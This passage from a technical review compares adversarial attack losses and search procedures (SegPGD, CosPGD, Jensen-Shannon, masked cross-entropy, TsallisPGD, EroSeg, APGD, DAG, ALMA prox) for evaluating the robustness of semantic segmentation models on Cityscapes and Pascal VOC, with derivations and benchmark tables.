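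Splitting a fixed number of passes into several short runs is riskier, because it can make the attack weaker or stronger. Rony and colleagues replaced the 40-step PGD run at each budget with four 10-step runs from different starting points, keeping the total at 520 passes. With cross-entropy and a target map on Cityscapes, the 40-step version fooled DeepLabV3+ with a median perturbation of 3.49/255, but the 10-step version failed on every image. For the untargeted attack on Pascal VOC, the 10-step version did better, with a median of 24.90/255 against 80.10/255 for the 40-step version.

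An attack can stop early, as soon as it reaches its goal. If an evaluation only tests whether 99% of the pixels can be wrong within a given budget, stopping early doesn't make the result less valid, since further passes can't change it. But if the evaluation measures how low pixel accuracy can go, or how small the perturbation can be, later passes might have improved the result.

DAG, which stops at 99%, needed about 63 passes on average with the larger of its two step sizes. It took 20 seconds per Cityscapes image on DeepLabV3+, compared with 162 for ALMA prox, but its median perturbation was about 26 times as large. Early stopping explains only part of this difference in perturbation size. Rony and colleagues point out that DAG accumulates gradients and has no mechanism to keep the perturbation small.

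**Lower precision.** Storing activations as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers halves the memory they take and often speeds up the computation, but rounding can remove the perturbation. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values in the upper half of the colour scale are almost exactly 1/255 apart, so a change of 0.24/255 will often vanish. In float16, another 16-bit format, they are about 0.12/255 apart. Keeping the image in 32 bits doesn't help if the model rounds it in the first layer.

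Small gradients can also be rounded to zero in float16. If the loss is an average over 2,097,152 pixels, a pixel whose true class has a probability of 0.99 contributes a derivative of about 0.01 / 2,097,152, or 5 × 10⁻⁹, with respect to that class's logit. The smallest positive number in float16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so this derivative becomes zero. The attack then gets no gradient from the pixels that the model classifies most confidently, which are the ones it still has to change. Multiplying the loss by a large constant solves this problem without affecting PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. The attacker should still test the finished perturbation on the model at its normal precision.

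### Savings that change the test

Attacking smaller images, crops or a subset of the dataset may leave the attack as strong as before, but it measures robustness only on those inputs. That robustness can be higher or lower than on the full-size images of the whole dataset.

Halving an image's width and height cuts the pixel count, and roughly the attack's time and memory, to a quarter. The result is valid for a model that works at the reduced size, but it doesn't carry over to a system that processes full-size images. A distant pedestrian 40 pixels tall shrinks to 20, and the model may miss it even without an attack. A perturbation computed for the small image also can't be added directly to the original.

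Attacking only a crop of each image takes less memory and computing time. Croce and colleagues scale each Pascal VOC image to 512 by 512 pixels and attack the central 473 by 473. This leaves out only 15% of the pixels, but a crop of the same size would leave out almost 90% of a full-size Cityscapes image. Matyasko and colleagues also evaluate on central crops.

Cropping removes context that the model would otherwise use, and it stops the attacker from changing pixels outside the crop. In Long and colleagues' network, each output score depends on a 404-pixel window of the image, and this window fits completely inside a 473-pixel crop for only about 2% of the pixels. Cropping also excludes anything near the edge of the image.

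The choice of protocol can change scores even without an attack. For one published robust model, Croce and colleagues report an mIoU of 76.6% on clean Pascal VOC crops, while Halmosi and colleagues measured 73.5% on whole images. They reproduced published values when they followed the original protocols, which suggests that the difference comes from how the images were prepared.

**Overlapping tiles.** Some earlier evaluations covered the image with overlapping crops, attacked each crop, and averaged the predictions where crops overlapped. This limits the memory needed for each pass but not the total time, since the model processes overlapping pixels more than once. Halmosi and colleagues note that the averaging improves the predictions, much as combining several models would. If each crop gets its own perturbation, a pixel in an overlap can also have two different attacked values, which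 no single image could contain.

**Subsets of images.** Attacking a random sample of the images takes proportionally less time but adds sampling error. Croce and colleagues compared their attacks with ALMA prox on only 160 images. For ALMA prox's failure rate of 77%, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points with 160 images and about 2 with 1,449, the size of the whole validation set. The 77-point gap they found is far larger than the margin of error at either size, but a 3-point gap between two attacks could be due to chance.

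mIoU is less reliable than pixel accuracy on small samples. Each of the 19 Cityscapes classes contributes up to 5.3 percentage points to mIoU, and a rare class such as "train" may appear in only a few of the sampled images, or in none.

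## Which pixels drive the attack: the choice of loss

Two attacks with the same perturbation budget and number of forward-backward passes can do very different amounts of damage. Matyasko and colleagues ran 300 updates per image against an adversarially trained UPerNet model on Pascal VOC, with a budget of 12/255. Pixel accuracy under attack was 53.1% with cross-entropy as the attack loss and 30.7% with the loss they propose. The attack loss determines how much each pixel influences an update, and cross-entropy gives the most influence to pixels that are already misclassified.

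### Why wrong pixels dominate cross-entropy

PGD changes the image along the gradient of the summed loss. Croce and colleagues write this gradient as a sum over pixels:

∇ₓ Σₐ L(uₐ, yₐ) = Σₐ Σₖ (∂L/∂uₐₖ) · ∇ₓuₐₖ

where a runs over the pixels, k runs over the classes, and uₐₖ is the logit of class k at pixel a. Each term has two factors. The first, ∂L/∂uₐₖ, is the rate at which the loss changes with the logit, and it depends only on the loss and the predicted probabilities. The second, ∇ₓuₐₖ, is the rate at which the logit changes with the image, and it depends on the network. Choosing a different loss changes only the first factor.

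For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to a logit is pₖ for a wrong class and p − 1 for the true class, where p is the probability of the true class. Taken together, a pixel's K derivatives form its logit gradient, and Croce and colleagues prove that the length of this vector satisfies

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖∇ᵤL‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

Both bounds grow as p falls, so pixels that are more confidently wrong have larger gradients. The gradient's squared length is (1 − p)² for the true class plus the squares of all the other probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives the lower bound. That sum is at most (1 − p)², so the upper bound on the squared length can be tightened to 2(1 − p)². With 19 classes, the length is therefore between 1.03 and 1.41 times (1 − p).

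With two classes, the length of the logit gradient is exactly √2 × (1 − p). A correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 has a gradient of length 0.14. For a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01, the length is 1.40, about ten times as long, although the attack gains nothing by pushing that pixel further.

Suppose an attack on such a model has made 90% of the pixels wrong, each with p = 0.01, and the other 10% are still correct, each with p = 0.9. The pixels that the attack still has to change then contribute only 1.1% of the summed lengths.

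Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so an attack can keep raising the loss on pixels that are already misclassified. Lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001 at such a pixel adds 4.6 to its loss without changing the prediction, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 at a correctly classified pixel flips the prediction but adds only 0.8. In an image classifier, a higher loss brings the attacker closer to the one error that matters.

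In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet on Pascal VOC and recorded the loss of correctly and incorrectly classified pixels separately at each update. The incorrectly classified pixels made up most of the total loss.

### Logit gradients and image gradients

The argument so far covers only the first factor, but the change to the image depends on the product of both. Suppose the wrong pixel's logits respond to the image at a rate of 0.05, and the correct pixel's at a rate of 1. Their contributions are then 0.07 and 0.14, so the correct pixel has more influence despite its smaller logit gradient. Contributions from different pixels can also cancel out.

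Directly measuring each pixel's contribution to the gradient at the image would take a separate backward pass for every pixel. At the 0.35 seconds per pass that Rony and colleagues measured for their largest model, one Cityscapes image would take more than eight days. Measuring a random sample of pixels would be feasible, but the published evidence for the argument is mostly indirect. It shows that attacks do more damage when researchers give misclassified pixels less weight.

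### SegPGD

Gu and colleagues give correct and wrong pixels separate weights. Their attack, SegPGD, maximises

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ_correct Lⱼ + λ/N · Σ_wrong Lₖ, with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

where N is the number of pixels, t is the current update, T is the total number of updates, and each Lⱼ or Lₖ is one pixel's cross-entropy. At the first update, λ is 0 and only correct pixels count. Halfway through, λ is about 0.25, so correct pixels get three times the weight of wrong ones. At the end, λ is almost 0.5 and the loss is nearly ordinary cross-entropy again.

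Gu and colleagues found that increasing λ during the attack worked better than holding it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. When λ is 0, the attack ignores wrong pixels, so an update aimed at other pixels can make them correct again. They tested SegPGD on eight models, covering two architectures, two datasets, and training with and without attacked images. SegPGD left a lower mIoU than PGD after the same number of updates.

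However, the schedule's advantage ends early. In the two-class example, the wrong pixel's gradient is 9.9 times as long as the correct pixel's, so the correct pixel has more influence only while λ is below 0.092. SegPGD passes that value after about 18% of its updates, or 55 out of 300. From then on, the confidently wrong pixel has more influence, although less than it would with plain cross-entropy.

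SegPGD also treats all correct pixels alike, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99, and changes a pixel's weight abruptly when its prediction flips. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) argues that this makes the direction of the updates fluctuate. In its test on a DeepLabV3 model, the difference between successive SegPGD gradients grew over 100 updates.

### CosPGD

CosPGD replaces the two weights with a continuous one. It multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the vector of predicted probabilities and the true label, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This simplifies to

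weight = p / ‖p‖₂

where ‖p‖₂ is the length of the pixel's whole probability vector. In the two-class example, the weight is 0.99 for the correct pixel and 0.01 for the wrong one. A small change in the logits can change the weight only slightly, which Agnihotri and colleagues prove for any smooth way of normalising the model's output. In their measurements, CosPGD's gradients changed by a steady amount from one update to the next, and reversed direction less often than those of PGD or SegPGD.

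After 100 updates at about 8/255 on Pascal VOC, DeepLabV3 kept an mIoU of 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD. The example images suggest a reason for the difference. In one, PGD and SegPGD changed most of the segmentation to a class that was present in part of the photograph, so the prediction in that part was still correct. CosPGD changed that part to a third class.

A stronger attack can also rank models correctly in fewer updates. Under SegPGD, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three updates, but less robust from five updates on. Under CosPGD, PSPNet already looked less robust after three.

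The published update takes the gradient of the weight as well as the cross-entropy. Lowering p raises the cross-entropy but reduces the weight, and with two classes their product is highest at p ≈ 0.4. Below that point, following the gradient raises p, which moves a misclassified pixel back toward the correct class. Treating the weight as a constant when computing the gradient avoids this.

### The Jensen-Shannon loss

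Croce and colleagues chose a loss that reduces the influence of wrong pixels without a separate weight. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, by comparing each with their average. Applied to a pixel's prediction and its true label, it is

L = ½ · [ log(2/(1 + p)) + p · log(2p/(1 + p)) + (1 − p) · log 2 ]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the model is certain of the true class and rises to log 2, or 0.69, as that class's probability p approaches 0, so no pixel can contribute more than 0.69 to the loss. Its logit gradient equals that of cross-entropy multiplied by ½ · p · log((1 + p)/p), which approaches 0 as p does. In the two-class example, the gradient has a length of 0.048 for the correct pixel and 0.032 for the wrong one. Only the ratio between these lengths matters, since PGD discards the overall scale.

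This loss gives the most weight to pixels near the decision boundary. With two classes, the gradient is largest at p ≈ 0.32, where the pixel is already misclassified but could easily flip back. The attack keeps pushing such pixels until they are misclassified by a safe margin. The drawback is that it puts less weight on pixels that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, which are the last ones left to flip when the budget is large.

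It is also poorly suited to targeted attacks, because it gives almost no gradient to the pixels furthest from their target class. Croce and colleagues nevertheless used it for their "grass" and "sky" attack. CosPGD handles targeted attacks by switching its weight to one minus the cosine similarity.

### Masked cross-entropy and its class-balanced version

Masked cross-entropy keeps the ordinary loss for correct pixels and sets it to zero for wrong ones:

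L = [ argmaxₖ uₖ = y ] · (−log p)

This is SegPGD with λ fixed at 0, and the DAG attack uses the same principle.

Dropping misclassified pixels from the loss can make them oscillate between wrong and correct. Suppose an update lowers the probability p of a pixel's correct class from 0.55 to 0.45 in a two-class model. The pixel is now misclassified, so it drops out of the loss. The next update is computed only from the other pixels and happens to raise this pixel's p to 0.52. The pixel is correct again and re-enters the loss, and the cycle can repeat until the attack ends.

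The mask also makes the loss a misleading measure of progress. At p = 0.55 the pixel contributes 0.60 to the loss, and at p = 0.45 it contributes nothing, so the total falls when the attack succeeds on that pixel. This is a problem for an optimiser that adjusts its steps according to whether the loss is rising, so Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when computing the gradient and use the unmasked loss to adjust the steps.

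Despite the risk, masked cross-entropy produced the lowest pixel accuracy of five single attacks in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and budget tested. This seems to contradict Gu and colleagues, who found that attacking only correctly classified pixels worked badly. Step size may explain part of the discrepancy. Gu and colleagues used steps of 0.01, almost a third of their budget, and a large step is more likely to carry a pixel back across the decision boundary.

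The budget matters too. On the robust UPerNet model for Pascal VOC, Croce and colleagues measured these pixel accuracies:

| Budget | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy | Class-balanced masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.7% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| 8/255 | 73.9% | 74.0% | 77.4% |
| 12/255 | 38.6% | 31.5% | 36.9% |

They conjecture that with a large budget, the attack can push misclassified pixels far from the decision boundary, where they rarely flip back, and then concentrate on the remaining pixels. With a small budget, most flipped pixels stay close to the boundary, so the attack has to keep working on them.

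The class-balanced version divides each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels of its true class in the training set. If road fills 100 times as many pixels as bicycle, a bicycle pixel gets 100 times the weight of a road pixel. This version is meant to lower mIoU, which counts every class equally, and Croce and colleagues derive it from an upper bound on mIoU. It gave the lowest mIoU of the five attacks in 15 of the 18 combinations. At 12/255 on the UPerNet model, it left an mIoU of 6.7%, against 10.3% for the unbalanced version, but it left pixel accuracy 5.4 points higher because it gives little weight to the common classes that fill most of the image. At 4/255 it was the weakest of the three losses on both measures.

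### TsallisPGD

Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses with one adjustable parameter, q:

L = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 0 it is 1 − p. For q below 1, the loss can't exceed 1/(1 − q), and its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). Unlike CosPGD's product, this loss always rises as p falls, so making a wrong pixel less wrong never increases it.

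With q = 0, the multiplier is p. The correct pixel's gradient falls from 0.14 to 0.127, and the wrong pixel's from 1.40 to 0.014. In the image where 10% of the pixels were still correct, the correct pixels' share of the summed gradient lengths rises from 1.1% to about half.

The parameter determines which pixels have the most influence. The lower bound on the gradient's length, which is exact for two classes, peaks at

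p = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

The peak is at p = 0.75 for q = −2, at 0.5 for q = 0, and at 0.33 for q = 0.5. As q approaches 1, the peak moves toward 0, which is the problem with cross-entropy.

The next table compares the losses in the two-class case. Each number is the length of a pixel's logit gradient divided by that of a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9. The CosPGD row treats the weight as a constant.

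| Loss | Correct, p = 0.99 | Correct, p = 0.9 | Correct, p = 0.6 | Wrong, p = 0.4 | Wrong, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.1 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.1 | 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tsallis, q = 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
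| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | below 0.1 |

CosPGD is close to the Tsallis loss with q = 0, and Jensen-Shannon is close to the one with q = 0.5. The losses differ most in the last column. All of these losses give a pixel with p = 0.99 only about a tenth of the influence of one with p = 0.9, so none of them concentrates on the pixels with the highest confidence.

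### Why no single value of q is best

Matyasko and colleagues first tested constant values of q. The table gives the robust UPerNet model's remaining pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC. The last column keeps the most damaging results from several runs with different values of q.

| Budget | q = −3 | q = −2 | q = −1 | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.0% | 89.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
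| 8/255 | 76.4% | 75.1% | 73.9% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 77.4% | 71.2% |
| 12/255 | 32.3% | 31.6% | 31.5% | 34.2% | 38.5% | 52.4% | 27.2% |

The best value falls from 0.5 to 0 to −1 as the budget grows, which fits the conjecture of Croce and colleagues. At 4/255, nearly 90% of the pixels stay correct whatever the loss, and the only predictions that can change are those of pixels near the decision boundary, on either side. A loss that peaks at p = 0.33 works on both groups. At 12/255, the attack flips about two thirds of the pixels. The pixels that are still correct have higher confidence, and a loss that peaks at 0.67 gives them more weight.

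A Segmenter model on ADE20K shows the same pattern, with best values of 0.5, 0 and −1. The pattern doesn't hold for an adversarially trained PSPNet on Cityscapes, where q = −2 gave the lowest pixel accuracy at the smallest budget and q = −1 gave the lowest at the two larger ones. At two of the three budgets, the best q for mIoU differed from the best q for pixel accuracy. So no simple rule predicts the best q from the budget alone.

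Combining runs with different values of q strengthens the attack, even when the other runs are weaker than the best one. At 12/255, the best constant q left 31.5% of the pixels correct and the combination left 27.2%, which means that different values of q work best on different images. However, the combination takes several times as many passes.

TsallisPGD is designed to get part of this benefit from one run by changing q during the attack. Matyasko and colleagues tested six linear schedules on separate validation images and chose the one that goes from −2 to 1. The peak starts at p = 0.75, reaches 0.5 after two thirds of the updates, and then moves quickly towards 0. Like SegPGD, the attack ends with cross-entropy, which pushes newly flipped pixels further from the boundary, but it shifts influence to wrong pixels much later. In the two-class example, the wrong pixel with p = 0.01 gains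 more influence than the correct one with p = 0.9 after 83% of TsallisPGD's updates, when q passes 0.49, compared with 18% of SegPGD's.

### How the losses compare

In their main experiment, Matyasko and colleagues tested six losses on seven models at three budgets, for 21 settings in all. Every attack ran for 300 updates with the same optimiser, an adaptive version of PGD. In each setting the strongest attack gets rank 1 and the weakest rank 6. The last two columns give pixel accuracy for the robust UPerNet model on Pascal VOC at 12/255, first from this experiment and then from the earlier one by Croce and colleagues.

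| Attack loss | Average rank, pixel accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | UPerNet, same optimiser | UPerNet, Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 30.7% | – |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 34.6% | 56.6% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 38.4% | 38.6% |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 35.9% | 45.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 53.1% | – |

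Plain cross-entropy is the weakest loss in almost every case, often by a wide margin. This is the best evidence that weighting pixels matters, because the attacks differ only in their loss.

The order among the other five is much less certain. TsallisPGD left the lowest pixel accuracy in 16 of the 21 settings, but tied in seven of those. In the nine it won outright, it led the next best loss by at most 0.8 percentage points, and by 0.2 or less in six of them. In the five it lost, it was behind by up to 1.4 points. When Croce and colleagues repeated single attacks from different random starting points, the standard deviation was up to 0.4 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Average rank doesn't show how small the differences are, because it counts a win by 0.1 points the same as a win by 20.

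TsallisPGD's main advantage is consistency, as it came first or close to first at every budget with the same schedule. Masked cross-entropy is about as strong at large budgets, but at 4/255 on the robust UPerNet model it did slightly less damage than plain cross-entropy (89.2% against 89.0%).

The last two columns show how much a comparison of losses depends on the rest of the attack. The scores for masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon hardly differ between the two experiments. CosPGD's score fell by 22.0 points and SegPGD's by 9.4, and both went from weaker than Jensen-Shannon to stronger. Croce and colleagues had run their own losses with the adaptive optimiser, but had run SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD and step sizes chosen by a small search. Part of the advantage they reported for their losses therefore came from the optimiser.

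CosPGD may have improved more than SegPGD because the earlier experiment also used a different formula for it. Croce and colleagues had no published code to work from, and their version normalises the logits with a sigmoid, which maps each logit to between 0 and 1 independently, whereas with softmax a higher logit for one class lowers the values of the others. For example, a misclassified pixel with a logit of 4 for the true class and 8.6 for the other has a softmax probability of p = 0.01 for the true class. Its weight is also 0.01 with softmax, but 0.70 with a sigmoid, because the sigmoid maps both logits to almost 1. A correctly classified pixel with logits of 6.2 and 4 gets a sigmoid weight of 0.71, nearly the same, so the attack behaves much like one using plain cross-entropy.

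### EroSeg and the order of attack

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, propose what sounds like the opposite order. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with the correct pixels that the model is least sure of and works its way up to the more confident ones. It uses cross-entropy only on correct pixels whose confidence is below a threshold, which begins at 0.8 and rises with each update:

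τₜ = 1 − (1 − 0.8) · e^(−0.8t)

They reason that a segmentation model uses each pixel's surroundings to correct local errors, so it smooths away an isolated change. The uncertain pixels are typically at object boundaries and in complex textures. Once their predictions have flipped, they no longer help the model classify neighbouring pixels correctly, and the errors can spread inwards.

In a preliminary test, Song and colleagues found that attacking only the correct pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect. One possible explanation is that these pixels are far from the decision boundary. With two classes, the attack must close a gap of 1.4 between the logits to flip a pixel at p = 0.8. The gap is 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 9.2 at p = 0.9999. With only a few updates, the attack flips more pixels if it starts with those near the boundary. Because predictions for neighbouring pixels depend on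 overlapping parts of the image, those first updates may also lower the confidence of pixels that the loss doesn't yet include.

EroSeg and TsallisPGD differ less than their descriptions suggest. TsallisPGD's gradient initially peaks at p = 0.75, inside the range that EroSeg selects first, although Matyasko and colleagues describe their attack as starting with high-confidence pixels. A pixel at p = 0.99 initially has less than a tenth of the influence of one at 0.75. EroSeg is also selective only briefly. Its threshold is 0.91 after one update, 0.98 after three and 0.996 after five. From then on, EroSeg includes nearly all correctly classified pixels and amounts to masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects.

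The attacks differ more in their later steps. TsallisPGD shifts to pixels that are already misclassified and keeps them misclassified. EroSeg leaves these pixels out of its loss throughout, so they can flip back and forth between wrong and correct, as with any masked loss.

Song and colleagues report that, on Pascal VOC, EroSeg reduced the mIoU of normally trained DeepLabV3 and PSPNet models to below 3% in ten updates at 8/255, and that it beat PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD at every number of updates from 3 to 50. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the order in which EroSeg attacks pixels, because it also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. Favouring object pixels would help any loss when the measure is mIoU, since 20 of the 21 classes are objects, as it does the class-balanced masked loss. Comparing the attacks without the object weighting, on adversarially trained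 models and with the same optimiser, would separate the two effects.

### Why better attack losses did not make better training losses

Adversarial training uses a loss both to compute the perturbation and to adjust the model's weights. Croce and colleagues tried training with the losses they had designed for attacks and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

An attacker wants to ignore pixels that the model already gets badly wrong, but in training those pixels need the most correction. In the two-class case at p = 0.01, the gradient has length 1.40 for cross-entropy and 0.032 for Jensen-Shannon, so a model trained with Jensen-Shannon would learn little from its worst errors. Masked cross-entropy would be worse still, since it would train the model only on pixels that it already gets right.

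Training could still use a better loss for the perturbation and cross-entropy for the weights, but the gain is likely to be small at common training budgets. Croce and colleagues trained with a budget of 4/255. At that budget, the full 300-update attacks on their robust UPerNet model left pixel accuracy at 89.0% with cross-entropy and 88.7% with the best alternative.

Song and colleagues report gains from this split. They trained models on images attacked with seven updates, then tested them with 20 updates of PGD. On Pascal VOC, PSPNet kept an mIoU of 21.87% after training with EroSeg and 18.00% after training with PGD. For DeepLabV3, the figures were 26.59% and 25.13%. Both models scored lower after training with SegPGD than after training with PGD, even though SegPGD is the stronger attack, so training with a stronger attack doesn't always produce a more robust model.

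Two things weaken the case for EroSeg here. The PSPNet trained with it also scored 7 points higher than the PGD-trained one on clean images, so part of its lead under attack may reflect a more accurate model. The tests also used short attacks, with PGD maximising cross-entropy, so the scores under attack may drop with the stronger losses.

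## How the search is run: step sizes, shrinking budgets and smallest perturbations

An attack combines a loss with a procedure that optimises it. The procedure determines where the search starts, how far each update moves, and how large the perturbation may become during the search. Papers usually present the loss and procedure together, which makes it easy to attribute damage to the loss when the procedure caused it, or the reverse.

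### Adaptive step sizes

Plain PGD uses one step size throughout. Suppose the most damaging change to a red value is +5.2, in units of 1/255, and the step size is 1.5. Starting from the original image, the attack can reach +4.5 or +6 but nothing in between, so it alternates between them. With a step size of 0.1 it could reach +5.2 exactly, but only after 52 updates.

Adaptive PGD (APGD), which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein developed for image classifiers in 2020, starts with large steps. When progress on the loss stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. In the example, halving the step at +4.5 takes the red value to +5.25. The attacker also doesn't have to tune the step size for each model and budget.

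APGD needs a loss whose values can be compared from one update to the next, but the values of several segmentation losses can't be. TsallisPGD, for example, changes its parameter q during the attack. A misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 contributes 0.33 to the loss at q = −2 and 4.6 at q = 1, so the loss can rise even if the image stays the same. A step-size rule that compared the two values directly would treat this increase as progress, so the attack has to compare images at the same q. SegPGD has a similar problem because its pixel weights change with every update.

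Projected Adam (PAdam), which Halmosi and colleagues propose as an alternative to APGD, adapts the step separately for each colour value. It uses Adam, an optimiser common in model training. For each value, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and the update moves the value by

α · m / √v

where α is the step size. If the gradient keeps the same sign and size, the value moves by the full α. If it alternates between +1 and −1, the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel in m, and with Adam's usual settings the value moves by only about 5% of α. Plain PGD would move it by the full α each time, back and forth.

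Halmosi and colleagues use a variant called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far to keep a value's steps from growing again when its gradient becomes small for a while. They run 200 updates with a step size of 2/255 and project the image back into the budget after each one. PAdam-CE uses this procedure with plain cross-entropy as the loss, while PAdam-Cos uses it to lower the cosine similarity between the model's logits and the true labels.

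### Starting with a larger budget

In early experiments, Croce and colleagues found that attacks sometimes got stuck whatever loss they used, but that enlarging the budget eventually reduced the model's accuracy to zero. They concluded that the gradients were informative and that the problem was the search. They therefore used progressive radius reduction, which lets the attack exceed its budget at first. Following an earlier attack on image classifiers, they ran the first 30% of updates with a budget of 2ε, the next 30% with 1.5ε and the last 40% with ε.

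With ε = 8/255 and 300 updates, the attack runs as follows:

- It makes 90 updates with a budget of 16/255.
- It clips the result to 12/255 and makes 90 more updates from there.
- It clips the result to 8/255 and makes the last 120 updates.

A pixel's red value that started at 120 might rise to 136 in the first stage. The first clipping lowers it to 132, and the second lowers it to 128 if it is still at the limit. A value that has changed by only 5 passes through both clippings unchanged. The final image is always within the 8/255 budget, so it is a valid attack at that size.

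Searching at a larger budget first might help an 8/255 attack. On the robust UPerNet model for Pascal VOC, masked cross-entropy causes more than two thirds of the pixels to be misclassified at 12/255, but only about a quarter at 8/255. The attack can therefore start its last stage from a perturbation that changed the predictions for most of the image. Clipping this perturbation to 8/255 makes many pixels correct again, and the last 120 updates are used to maximize how many of them become wrong again.

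Accuracy falling to zero at large budgets is weaker evidence about the gradients than Croce and colleagues suggest, because the gradients could be good far from the original image and poor close to it. That would be another reason to start the search further away.

Croce and colleagues compared three ways to spend 300 updates on this model, using APGD throughout:

- one run of 300 updates at the final budget
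- three runs of 100 updates from different random starting points, keeping the best result
- one run of 300 updates with progressive radius reduction

They tested all three with each of their losses at 8/255 and 12/255. Radius reduction gave the lowest pixel accuracy in almost every case, with the largest gains at 12/255, and the lowest mIoU in every case. It also strengthened the combination of the three losses, so the gain is not limited to images that another loss would have succeeded on anyway. But they compared them on only one model, and the best ratio between the stages could differ for others.

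Restarts are standard in attacks on image classifiers, which make one prediction per image, so the attack succeeds if any run changes that prediction. In this comparison, using restarts also meant shortening each run to 100 updates, which weakens the attack. Full-length runs give nearly the same average score from any starting point, but a second run might still help on individual images.

Rony and colleagues found that the effect of restarts depends on the problem. They replaced one 40-step PGD run at each budget with four 10-step runs. With a logit-difference loss, the median perturbation for an untargeted attack on DeepLabV3+ fell from 7.22/255 to 4.42/255 on Pascal VOC. On Cityscapes it rose from 17.75/255 to 255/255, which means the attack failed on at least half of the images. Ten steps are probably too few to attack a two-million-pixel Cityscapes image, wherever the run starts.

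### DAG: adding up gradients

The binary search of Rony and colleagues starts a new attack for each budget. Dedicated minimal-perturbation attacks instead vary the perturbation size within a single run.

DAG, the attack of Xie and colleagues, is the simplest of these. Starting from an unchanged image, it repeats four steps:

1. Run the model and stop if it misclassifies at least 99% of the labelled pixels.
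2. For each pixel that is still correct, subtract the highest other logit from the logit of the true class, and add up these differences.
3. Compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the image.
4. Scale the gradient so that its largest entry equals the step size η, and subtract it from the perturbation.

Nothing in this loop makes the perturbation smaller. If an early update changed a colour value unnecessarily, the change stays unless a later gradient happens to reverse it.

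The scaling in the last step is also a poor fit for the l-infinity norm. Suppose one colour value has a gradient 100 times larger than the others. With η = 0.003, or 0.77/255, that value changes by 0.77/255 and the others by less than 0.01/255. The attack could have changed every value by 0.77/255 without increasing the norm. PGD makes such equal changes by taking the sign of the gradient.

On Cityscapes with DeepLabV3+, reducing DAG's step size η from 0.003 to 0.001 lowered the median perturbation only slightly, from 6.30/255 to 5.95/255, but raised the mean from 7.51/255 to 9.39/255. With the smaller steps, DAG found smaller perturbations for some images but used all 500 updates without succeeding on others, and each of these failures is counted as 255/255.

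### ALMA prox: one penalty per pixel

ALMA prox, an attack by Rony and colleagues, searches for a small perturbation throughout the run. It extends ALMA, an attack on image classifiers that uses an augmented Lagrangian method. Such methods replace each constraint with a penalty and adjust the penalty's weight depending on whether the current solution meets the constraint. ALMA prox has a constraint for every labelled pixel, instead of the single constraint in ALMA.

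**Measuring each pixel.** For pixel i, the attack computes

dᵢ = (logit of the true class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The value d is positive while the pixel is classified correctly and negative once it is misclassified. Because d is divided by the gap between the logits, multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't change it. A road pixel with logits of 6 for road, 4 for sidewalk and 1 for car has d = (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4. If the attack changes the first two logits to 4.5 and 5, d becomes (4.5 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.125.

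**Penalising each pixel.** The attack then minimises

‖δ‖∞ + Σᵢ P(dᵢ, ρᵢ, μᵢ)

over the pixels it currently includes, where each pixel has its own multiplier μ and penalty parameter ρ. The penalty is

- P = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 if d ≥ 0
- P = μd / (1 − max(1, ρ)·d) if d < 0

At the start, every pixel has μ = 1 and ρ = 0.01. The slope of the penalty is 1.01 for the correctly classified pixel with d = 0.4 and 0.79 for the misclassified one with d = −0.125. The slope falls to 0.25 at d = −1, so the attack gains less and less from pushing a misclassified pixel further.

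These differences grow during the run. After each update, the attack raises μ for pixels that are still correct and lowers it for those that are wrong. It also doubles ρ at intervals for pixels that have made too little progress, which makes their penalties grow faster. TsallisPGD and CosPGD calculate a pixel's weight from its current probabilities, but in ALMA prox the weight also depends on how hard the pixel has been to flip so far.

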